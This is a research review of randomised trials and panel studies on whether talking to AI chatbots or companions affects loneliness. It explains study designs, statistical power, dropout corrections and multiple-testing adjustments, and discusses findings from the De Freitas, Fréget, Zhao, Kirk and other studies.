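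The effect of actual use is larger. The request produced 40 extra users, and they must account for the whole difference between the groups, which is 100 × 0.2 = 20 points. That is half a point each. In general, researchers divide the effect of assignment by the difference in use:

0.2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5 points

This assumes that the request affects loneliness only through the conversations, which would be false if the request itself made people brood on how lonely they were. The answer also applies only to people who use a chatbot because someone asks them to, and not to the 20 in 100 who would have used one anyway. Comparing the 60 who complied with the 40 who did not could mislead, because people chose whether to comply, and those with nothing else to do in the evening may have been the most likely to do so.

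Fréget and colleagues made their main result the effect of assigning people to daily conversations, whether or not they had them. This estimate is safer because it doesn't rely on an assumption about why people complied, but it understates the effect of daily conversations on the people who have them.

### Withdrawal, doses and panels

Researchers can't assign people to start using ChatGPT if they already use it every day, but they can pay randomly chosen users to stop, which is called a deactivation experiment. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in the treatment group and for one day in the control group. The one-day ban made the two groups' experiences more alike. Without it, people in the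 control group would have known they were the controls, and might have answered accordingly or lost interest.

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those most attached to it probably stayed out. The ban covered every use of AI, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the trial tests the loss of a tool more than that of a confidant. Giving up AI also may not reverse the effects of using it. If someone lost the habit of ringing her mother because she spent two years asking ChatGPT for recipes, two weeks without it may not restore the habit.

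In a dose-response design, different groups get different amounts of the same thing. Kirk and colleagues adjusted one model to five levels of relationship-seeking, or behaviour that invites a personal bond. Attachment peaked at a moderately high level of relationship-seeking, which a trial of only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed. The design also weakens demand effects, because participants don't know which of the five versions they have. To test repeated use, Kirk and colleagues compared people who talked to the AI for a month with 1,506 others who talked to it once. They do not treat this comparison as causal, because they recruited the two groups as separate studies instead of assigning people at random.

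Few trials last much longer than a month. Panel studies can run longer because they survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them to groups. Hedrih (2026) describes one that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Suppose that Ruth talks to a chatbot on 20 days in a typical month and usually scores 7 on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale, while Martin never uses one and scores 3. Ruth may have been lonelier than Martin long before she tried a chatbot, so the difference in their scores doesn't show that the chatbot made her lonelier.

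A panel lets researchers compare Ruth with herself. If her loneliness score tends to be 8 after months of heavy chatbot use and 6 after months of light use, nothing permanent about her, such as shyness, can explain the difference. Researchers can also check whether use in one month predicts loneliness in the next, or loneliness predicts use. But a temporary event could still mislead them. For example, a quarrel with her sister might lead Ruth to use the chatbot more in March and also leave her lonely in April.

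### The standard model

Researchers often analyse a randomised trial with an equation like the one that Fréget and colleagues published in advance:

Y2 = α + βT + γY1 + X′θ + ε

Y2 is a participant's score at the end of the trial, and Y1 is their score at the start. T is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for people in the control group. β is the effect of assignment, the average difference in final scores between people who started with the same score but were assigned to different groups. γ measures how much of a difference in starting scores remains at the end. If γ is 0.7, someone who started one point lonelier than another person in the same group will tend to finish 0.7 points lonelier.

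X is a list of background facts, which in the French trial includes age, education, relationship status and how often the person works from home. θ is the list of their weights. α is a constant that sets the general level of the scores. ε is everything else that affects the final score, such as a bad night's sleep or a broken hip. If α is 1.5, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.7, and we ignore background, someone who starts at 6 should finish at about 5.7 in the control group and 5.8 in the treatment group.

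β measures a causal effect only because chance decided T. If people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, β would also reflect their reasons for choosing, and adding facts to X would help only with reasons that someone had thought to record. In a randomised trial, Y1 and X have the humbler job of reducing noise. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, starting scores account for about half of the variation in final scores (0.7² = 0.49), which makes a small effect easier to see.

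### How many people does a trial need?

Two groups will always differ a little by chance. A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that a trial can detect with 80% power is about

2.8 × √(2/n) SD

The square root gives the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that size. If the true effect were 1.96 times that size, about half of all trials would miss significance, so researchers add 0.84, for a total of 2.8, which raises the share of trials that reach significance to 80%. With 4,000 people per group, √(2/4000) is 0.022, so the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or about 0.06 SD. Fréget and colleagues planned on that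 basis, starting with 10,000 people and expecting a fifth to drop out. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the finished trial had 12,365 people.

A before-and-after study with one group of n people can reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 ÷ √n or larger, measured in SDs of people's changes. For ten people this is 0.89, and a further correction for very small samples brings it close to 1. So the Loving AI pilot could reliably detect only a very large effect. When a study this small does find a significant result, the estimate is likely to be too large, because only large estimates can reach significance.

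| Trial | People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loving AI pilot | 10, no control group | about 1 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 and 77 | 0.45 SD |
| Li | about 99 | 0.40 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | 263 and 237 | 0.25 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues, emotional or political talk | about 910 | 0.13 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues, as planned | 4,000 | 0.06 SD |

All these figures except the pilot's come from the two-group formula and assume that researchers use only final scores. Adjusting for starting scores would shrink the figures by more than a quarter if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. Repeated surveys also help, and are part of the reason Zhao and colleagues could detect a fall in loneliness of only 0.10 SD. Even so, the small trials are weak evidence that chatbots have no effect. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant change in loneliness, but they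 could easily have missed a benefit or harm of 0.2 SD. A trial needs four times as many people to halve the smallest effect it can detect.

### Dropout

Groups that are alike at the start of a trial may differ by the end if people drop out. In the deactivation trial, 85.9% of the treatment group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Money may be the reason, since the treatment group's bonus was $80 for two weeks without AI and the control group's was $5.71 for one day. If the controls who left were mostly contented people with busy lives, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

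Fréget and colleagues planned to check for this problem with Lee bounds, a method from the economist David Lee that removes the surplus finishers from the group in which more people finished. In the deactivation trial, that would be 36 of the 263 people who finished in the treatment group, or about 13.5% ((85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9). Nobody knows which 36 to remove, so researchers calculate the effect twice, first without the 36 loneliest people and then without the 36 least lonely. The true effect on people who would have finished in either group should lie between the two results, provided that the longer ban did not cause anyone to drop out.

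If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, each of these worst cases moves the treatment group's average by about 0.25 SD, more than twice the effect that Zhao and colleagues report. Zhao and colleagues also weighted the participants who finished to make up for those who left, and got similar estimates. That is reassuring if the information they recorded about participants explains why some left. Trials that lose few people mostly avoid this problem. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

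### Many outcomes and advance plans

A trial that measures many outcomes is likely to produce false positives. If a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Fréget and colleagues sorted their outcomes into three families (wellbeing, relationships, and time spent with others) and planned to apply the Romano–Wolf correction within each. This method resamples the data many times to estimate how extreme the strongest result in a family would be by chance. The strongest actual result has to exceed that threshold, the next strongest has to exceed a slightly lower one, and so on. The correction is less strict than dividing 5% by the number of outcomes, because it accounts for how loneliness, happiness and life satisfaction tend to move together.

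Zhao and colleagues did not correct their main loneliness result for multiple tests, because they had named loneliness in advance as a separate prediction. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the ban had no effect, was 0.028. They had made one other such prediction, about emotional state. Doubling the p-value to allow for two tests gives 0.056, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this correction is needed, but the result is not overwhelming.

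Preregistration means publishing the planned outcomes and analysis before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot pick whichever measure happened to improve. The Loving AI participants answered questions about resilience before and after meeting Sophia, but the paper's list of findings does not mention resilience, so readers can't tell whether it rose or fell. The French team, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), registered their trial three weeks before the conversations began and gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, they report that the treatment group became lonelier, and the registration shows that they did not choose loneliness as an outcome after seeing the results.

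Researchers may still depart from a plan if they say so. Zhao and colleagues planned to compare the first and last surveys of the trial but used all five in their main analysis. They disclose the change and report that an analysis closer to the original plan gives similar estimates.

### Blinding, follow-up and changing models

In many drug trials, patients don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo, but researchers can't hide from people that they are talking to a chatbot or have just given one up. Someone who has spent two weeks without AI may report feeling closer to friends because she believes time away from screens is good for her. Researchers can hide their purpose, as Mossbridge and colleagues did by not telling participants that the conversation would concern self-transcendence. They can also compare versions of a chatbot that participants can't easily tell apart, or measure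 something other than opinions, such as heart rate. Politeness is unlikely to affect heart rate, but expectation can, since a person who expects to relax may really relax.

The timing of the last survey can change the conclusion. Luettgau and colleagues found that personal advice lowered wellbeing at first, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. If they had stopped surveying on the first day, they would have reported only the harm. Other effects may take longer to appear, since friendships fade over months. The French plan has no survey after the 28 days. Zhao and colleagues followed up with participants two weeks after their trial ended, and Guingrich and Graziano did so after four weeks.

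The chatbot can also change while a study is running. The night before testing its last three participants, the Loving AI team programmed Sophia to mirror people's blinks, and those three felt the strongest connection. Companies make such changes on a much larger scale. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 825,000 exchanges that 300 users donated. These users increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion, and conversations in which they followed one of its suggestions quadrupled. A rise in loneliness during a year-long panel might therefore come from a new model rather than from heavier use.

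Researchers can keep a chatbot from changing during a study by freezing the model. Luettgau and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Kirk and colleagues ran their own copy of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. All participants then talk to the same system, but the public may be using newer models by the time the results appear. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Fréget and colleagues instead let people use any AI tool they liked. Their results apply to products that people were using in early 2026, but can't show which features of those products made the difference.

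## Does talking to an AI make people feel better at the time?

It usually does, if the chatbot is friendly. After talking to one for 15 minutes, people tend to report being 0.2 to 0.3 SD less lonely than before. Most of the evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a preprint describing six studies. The *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version under the same title in 2026, with a more cautious claim about how long the relief lasts.

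### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues first looked at what users write unprompted. About 5% of 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, explicitly mentioned loneliness, and these lasted nearly twice as long as the rest. In App Store reviews, 19.5% of Replika's reviewers mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app 4.7 stars on average, and the others gave it 4.0. So some lonely people seek out and like companion apps, but anyone the app made lonelier may have deleted it without writing a review.

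In a test of whether a chatbot helps with loneliness, online workers rated how lonely they felt from 0 to 100 before and after spending 15 minutes on one activity. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3 with instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. The researchers told some participants that Jessie was a person, and from that group analysed only the 37% who believed it.

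| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, known to be an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 SD |
| Chatbot, believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 SD |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 SD |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 SD (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 SD |

The chatbot clearly did better than sitting alone with one's thoughts, which made people lonelier. The evidence for the other comparisons is weaker. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched a human partner and beat YouTube, but they report only separate tests of each group's change. A direct comparison, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, gives the chatbot a 3.7-point advantage over YouTube with a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so chance could explain it. The chatbot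 and the human partner differ by less than half a point, but the margin of error is nearly 7 points, so a human partner could be twice as helpful. The partner was also a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend.

Participants felt more relief than they had expected. On a combined measure of loneliness and disconnection, they predicted a score of 43.6 after talking to the chatbot but reported 34.5. This makes it less likely that they were reporting the benefit they expected. But they underestimated the benefit of YouTube by almost as much (45.1 predicted, 36.8 reported), so perhaps people are bad at predicting how much a pleasant 15-minute activity will help them.

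### A week of daily conversations

In April 2024, the team asked one group to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. A control group rated their loneliness once a day without talking to Jessie. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and could draw on notes from earlier conversations. Among the 314 people who completed all seven sessions, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (0.20 SD). The fall was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that.

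If these falls had lasted, seven of them would have lowered loneliness by about 41 points, which is more than the average participant's score could fall. Most of the relief must therefore have worn off by the next session. Over the week, loneliness fell by 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group, but by 1.4 points a day in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring.

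They also report that the chatbot group was about 5 points less lonely than the control group, but the chatbot group gave their ratings just after a conversation, while the control group gave theirs at no particular moment. The control group's averages were between 33 and 37 on the three days for which the preprint gives them, so the chatbot users seem to have started their sessions about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. A user could feel 6 points less lonely after a session every evening and still be as lonely as ever by the following afternoon. The preprint's abstract describes the chatbot as reducing loneliness "over the course of a week", whereas the journal's abstract refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

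Longer trials support the same caution. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the lift in mood after each conversation faded over a month. In Li's two-week trial, only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC.

Asking people about their loneliness twice in 20 minutes could also produce a demand effect. The team therefore ran another experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used a chatbot limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, a difference of 0.40 SD. So the opening question did not create the effect, but participants could still guess why they were being asked about loneliness after 15 minutes with a caring chatbot.

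Dropout is less of a worry. In the week-long study, 23% of the chatbot group left, compared with 14% of the control group. People who found Jessie tiresome may have been the most likely to leave, but the results were similar when the researchers included the people who left.

De Freitas reported in a seminar talk that lonelier people gain more from AI companions, according to a business school's account, Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). This would matter if it held up, since companion apps are meant for lonely people. But part of the pattern would appear with any activity, because of regression to the mean and because people who are less lonely at the start have little room to improve.

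### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think the companion works mainly by making people feel heard, which means feeling that a listener pays attention, understands them and responds with empathy and respect. To test this, they assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was the companion. The second was a general assistant told to be formal, concise and impersonal. The third declined everything except arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar tasks. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how heard they felt and how well the chatbot performed at tasks such as keeping track of the conversation.

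| Chatbot | Change in loneliness | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | −8.7 points | 71 | 82 |
| Formal assistant | −2.1 points | 25 | 69 |
| Limited chatbot | +0.5 points (not significant) | 12 | 51 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did. The team used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gap was due to feeling heard. Companion users scored 45.8 points higher on feeling heard than assistant users did. Among people using the same chatbot, with performance held equal, each extra point of feeling heard went with a drop of about 0.13 points in loneliness. Multiplying the two gives 6.1 points, nearly the whole gap. Performance accounted for much less of it.

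This randomised comparison is good evidence that a few lines of instructions can make people feel heard. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is what relieves loneliness, because the study did not randomise whether people felt heard. Participants also rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting, and someone who simply enjoyed the conversation might give favourable answers to both.

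People may instead benefit from putting their troubles into words, whoever receives them, or from being distracted. The journal version adds a test of both explanations and concludes that neither is enough to account for the effect. According to Sasin, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves disclosure without a listener, and more than YouTube, which offers distraction.

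Journaling may be better for self-esteem, however. For *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), researchers in Singapore had 52 people chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five days and keep a journal for five days, in random order. Participants saw more empathy in the AI after chatting, but had higher self-esteem after journaling. Self-esteem was one of ten exploratory measures, so the difference may be due to chance.

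### Warmth and depth

The companion and the assistant differed in many ways, including their names and the notice that appeared while they composed a reply. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva varied fewer things in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In the first, 163 Italians chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked with a warm chatbot, a factual one or one with its default settings. People who used the warm version felt more closeness, satisfaction and belonging. The default and factual versions had similar effects.

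The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied depth. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from an exercise psychologists use to make strangers feel close. Participants readily answered the personal questions, but depth increased closeness only indirectly. People who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it that way felt closer to it. Warmth mattered more than depth, so a chatbot that asks personal questions but replies coldly will probably not make people feel close to it.

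The key factor is what psychologists call perceived responsiveness, the impression that a partner understands, validates and cares about you. It is close to feeling heard, and it seems to have much the same effect with a chatbot as with a person. But both experiments used single short conversations with mostly young adults, and feeling close to a chatbot is not the same as feeling less lonely.

The result for the default chatbot suggests that findings about companions may not apply to ordinary assistants, which account for most emotional use. De Freitas and colleagues' formal assistant reduced loneliness by only 0.07 SD. Today's assistants may do better, since Telari observes that public chatbots have become warmer in style.

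### Does it matter that the listener is a machine?

When readers don't know who wrote a reply, they tend to find AI replies more compassionate than human ones. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. In the first of four experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten online writers. Readers rated the AI's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the human ones 3.50, a gap of 0.73 SD. Volunteers from a Toronto crisis line did no better than the online writers, though they train to help people by telephone, not in writing.

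The AI's advantage shrinks when readers know the source. Its lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points without labels to 0.38 with them, though readers still preferred the AI.

Those readers were judging replies to somebody else. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested how people react to replies they receive themselves. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and got a reply from Bing Chat or from another person. The researchers varied the label separately from the true source, so some people read an AI reply labelled as human and others read a human reply labelled as AI. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labelled as AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were truthful.

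Another way to isolate the effect of the label is to keep the words identical. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Perry and colleagues gave all 6,282 participants replies written by an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This makes sense, because it is easier to believe that a machine can identify a feeling than that it can share one. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a human writer had used AI.

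The penalty for an AI label is fairly small where its size is known. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an experiment with 1,050 people, participants rated advice labeled as human 0.27 SD more empathic than advice labeled as AI. Advice credited to a human with AI help did no better than advice credited to AI alone.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found only limited evidence that people rate advice lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In the first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. They were more satisfied with GPT-4's advice than with human advice, by 0.41 SD, and the label made no significant difference. But GPT-4's texts averaged 4.13 out of 5 when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, a gap of about 0.2 SD. The threshold for significance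 was a strict 1%, so the result is consistent with either a small penalty for the AI label or none. Participants rated GPT-4's texts higher than the human texts for recognising the friend's feelings and showing a wish to help, but not for seeming to share those feelings.

Outside experiments, people usually know that they are talking to an AI, so the relevant results are those with truthful labels. Apart from the group that was deceived, De Freitas and colleagues' participants knew that Jessie was an AI and still felt less lonely. An AI label may reduce the comfort people get from a chatbot, but it does not remove it.

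In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether each reply would come from a human or an AI, and the source was labelled truthfully. They chose humans 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard. They also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies.

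The most realistic of these studies used events from participants' own lives. The AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for feeling heard. This difference is hard to interpret because participants chose which events to share with the AI and which to share with humans. If they saved the most painful ones for humans, the humans had a harder task. The human replies also came from strangers who knew nothing about the person beyond a short description. Wenger and colleagues did not test replies from friends, which might be clumsier but mean more.

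## Does regular use over weeks make people less lonely?

Fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot relieves loneliness for a while, but the best evidence doesn't show that regular use reduces it over weeks. That evidence comes from five randomised trials, each lasting two to four weeks. Chatbots didn't reduce loneliness more than the alternative did in any of them. In the largest trial, people who held daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier than those who didn't. In the most recent, regular users became less lonely when they gave AI up.

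### Companions compared with games, journals and people

Guingrich and Graziano compared daily use of the companion app Replika with daily word games over 21 days. Among the 155 people who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale covering friendships, belonging and support. They also gave similar answers when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

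After one week and again after two, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than game players, averaging about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with just under 1.5. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater wish to connect with other people, but one of the three statements used to measure this desire was "I want or need support right now", which someone who felt lonely would also agree with.

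Guingrich and Graziano also measured how much people anthropomorphised Replika, meaning how far they attributed human qualities such as feelings and consciousness to it. The more people wanted company at the start, the more they anthropomorphised Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and the more they anthropomorphised it, the more they thought it had affected their relationships (0.52), mostly for the better. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and perceiving an effect. How lonely people were at the start did not predict how much they anthropomorphised Replika, and psychologically vulnerable participants did not report larger effects than others.

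However, these are opinions about Replika's effects, and the trial did not randomise how human Replika seemed. A woman who likes Replika may believe both that it has a mind and that it has improved her friendships, even if her friends notice no change. When Guingrich and Graziano used the social health scale instead, anthropomorphism was unrelated to people's scores. So the analysis may help explain who believes that a companion has changed their social life, but it can't show whether it actually has.

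In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of game players said they had kept playing, while 22% of Replika users said they had kept using the app. This counts against the idea that most people who try a companion app get hooked on it. But the participants had signed up for a paid study and were not looking for a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations shallow. Even so, six of the 65 Replika users who answered the survey were still chatting with the app.

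Li's two-week trial with first-year students compared the chatbot Sam and a one-sentence journal with a human alternative, texting another student. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other, and by about 2% among both the chatbot users and the journal writers. Only the fall among students with a human partner was statistically significant. (Percentages can make such changes look smaller than they are, because most loneliness scales don't start at zero. On a scale from 1 to 4, a fall from 2.00 to 1.82 is 9% of the score but 18% of the distance to the bottom.)

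UBC reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in their journals. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI has since surpassed. But a more empathetic model might not do better at reducing loneliness, since Sam was already more empathetic than the students' human partners.

Li suspects that the students missed the chance to support someone in return, which may be part of what makes people feel that they matter. They expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, and the human partners had other advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that each pair met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a third of the students with human partners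 exchanged contact details at the end. The partners were also fellow students, who might run into each other on campus or invite each other to a study group, so texting them is different from texting a stranger in another city.

The statistics also warrant some caution because two students who text each other affect each other's loneliness, so about 99 students in pairs provide less information than 99 independent people would. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, so they had limited room to improve, although those with human partners did.

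### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, gave ChatGPT to all 981 of their participants, so their trial can't show whether using it is better than not using it. Instead, they compared different ways of using it. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice, or talked to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Some chose their own topics, while others got a new prompt every day, either personal ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life") or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The three modes and three types of conversation made nine groups, and the researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

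In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 327 people using each mode, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD between modes, so large differences between these ways of using ChatGPT are unlikely, at least over four weeks.

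They had interpreted their results differently in the first version, from March 2025. They reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. They also reported that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did. The differences in loneliness were tiny, about 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

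The analysis in that version also held daily use constant, which can mislead when the condition changes how much people use the chatbot. People spoke with the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day but typed for 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than average, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical. If lonelier people are keener to use the chatbot, comparing these two people would make typing look worse than speaking, even if neither affected loneliness.

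In both versions, participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to continue, so this finding doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also been lonelier by the fourth. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't account for events during the study.

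The trial's random assignment allows a rough check on whether extra use makes people lonelier. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 1.8 more minutes a day than those assigned to typing. If extra minutes did serious harm, the voice group should have ended up noticeably lonelier, and it didn't. But 1.8 minutes is a small increase, and a livelier voice might have benefits that offset a small harm. Testing heavy use properly would require randomly assigning people to five minutes or an hour a day.

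Over the four weeks, average loneliness across all nine groups fell very slightly, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that went without a chatbot.

### Starting daily conversations and giving up AI

In the French trial, which had a large control group, Fréget and colleagues asked some participants to hold daily personal conversations with AI. After 28 days, these participants were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and lower in mood than the controls, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family. They found the conversations pleasant, though, so they probably would not have blamed them for these effects.

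Chance probably doesn't explain why harm appeared in every category, but the harm may be small. With about 6,000 people in each group, a trial can detect an effect of roughly 0.05 SD, which on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale could mean one person in ten changing one answer by one step. The working paper's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and describes the increase in emotional and social use of AI only as "substantial". These effects are averages over everyone assigned to the conversations, so they should understate the effect on people who actually talked to AI every day.

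The main weakness is that Fréget and colleagues gave the controls no daily task, so the cause may be a month of self-reflection rather than the chatbot. Self-reflection might also make people notice loneliness they had ignored, which would raise their scores without any change in their lives. The extra dinners eaten alone are harder to explain this way, since people can count dinners accurately whatever their mood. But someone who believes that AI isolates people might remember more solitary dinners.

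In the deactivation trial, from May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services for 306 people for two weeks and for a control group of 319 people for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, with a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. That group also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people than the control group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The ban did not change how long people worked.

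It also had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues similarly found no significant effect on psychosocial health in their month-long UK trial. So people could feel less lonely without feeling happier overall, but a two-week trial of this size could easily miss a small improvement in mood.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the people who had given up AI for two weeks were 0.16 SD less lonely than the controls. The margin of error was about 0.13 SD, so this doesn't show that the effect grew. It is surprising that the effect lasted once everyone could use AI again. The two-week group said they were still using it less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant. The effect may have lasted because people in the two-week group had revived friendships or got back into the habit of asking people for help.

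Uneven dropout is another possible explanation, especially for the follow-up, which only 442 of the original 625 people answered. People who had the longer ban also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. This may be because they relied less on AI, or because they were proud of completing a difficult task.

Among people who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group complied fully with the ban, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The estimates therefore probably understate the effect of two full weeks without AI on people like these.

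### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People, length | What the researchers compared | Loneliness | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Three modes and three types of conversation with ChatGPT | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference | No significant difference |
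| Li | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, another student or journal | Down 9% with a student, 2% with a chatbot or journal | A third of those with a human partner swapped contact details |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365, four weeks | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | Higher with AI | More dinners alone with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | No AI for fourteen days or for one | 0.10 SD lower after fourteen days | More in-person contact without AI |

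Trials as small as Guingrich and Graziano's and Li's would detect a change of 0.10 SD only about one time in ten, so these results conflict less than they seem to. But the trials differ in ways that could produce different effects.

The control groups are one such difference. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika users with people who played games. If time alone with a phone makes people lonelier, it would have affected both groups equally and the comparison would not show it, but the French result includes the effect of any time the conversations took up.

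The amount of time people spent with AI is a less convincing explanation. Fang and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for about two and a half hours in total, and Guingrich and Graziano's used Replika for a little over three. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up at least three and a half hours of AI use over two weeks, and many probably gave up far more. Yet people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did.

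Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, so going without it changes more. If so, three-week trials that introduce people to a chatbot would miss most of its effect. But the researchers did not randomise how long people had held an account, and the earliest users may differ in other ways. For instance, they may work from home more, which would give them more human contact to regain when they go without AI.

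The participants differed too. Li recruited students who were surrounded by thousands of potential friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly. None of the five trials selected people for severe loneliness. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Chinese study that did. Severely lonely students who talked to Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months, and improved more than students who received standard psychological support. If both groups were equally lonely at the start, regression to the mean can't explain the difference between them.

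That is the strongest evidence against a general conclusion that companions don't help, and it concerns the people they could most plausibly help. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. This is much weaker evidence, because regression to the mean could produce a decline in a single group.

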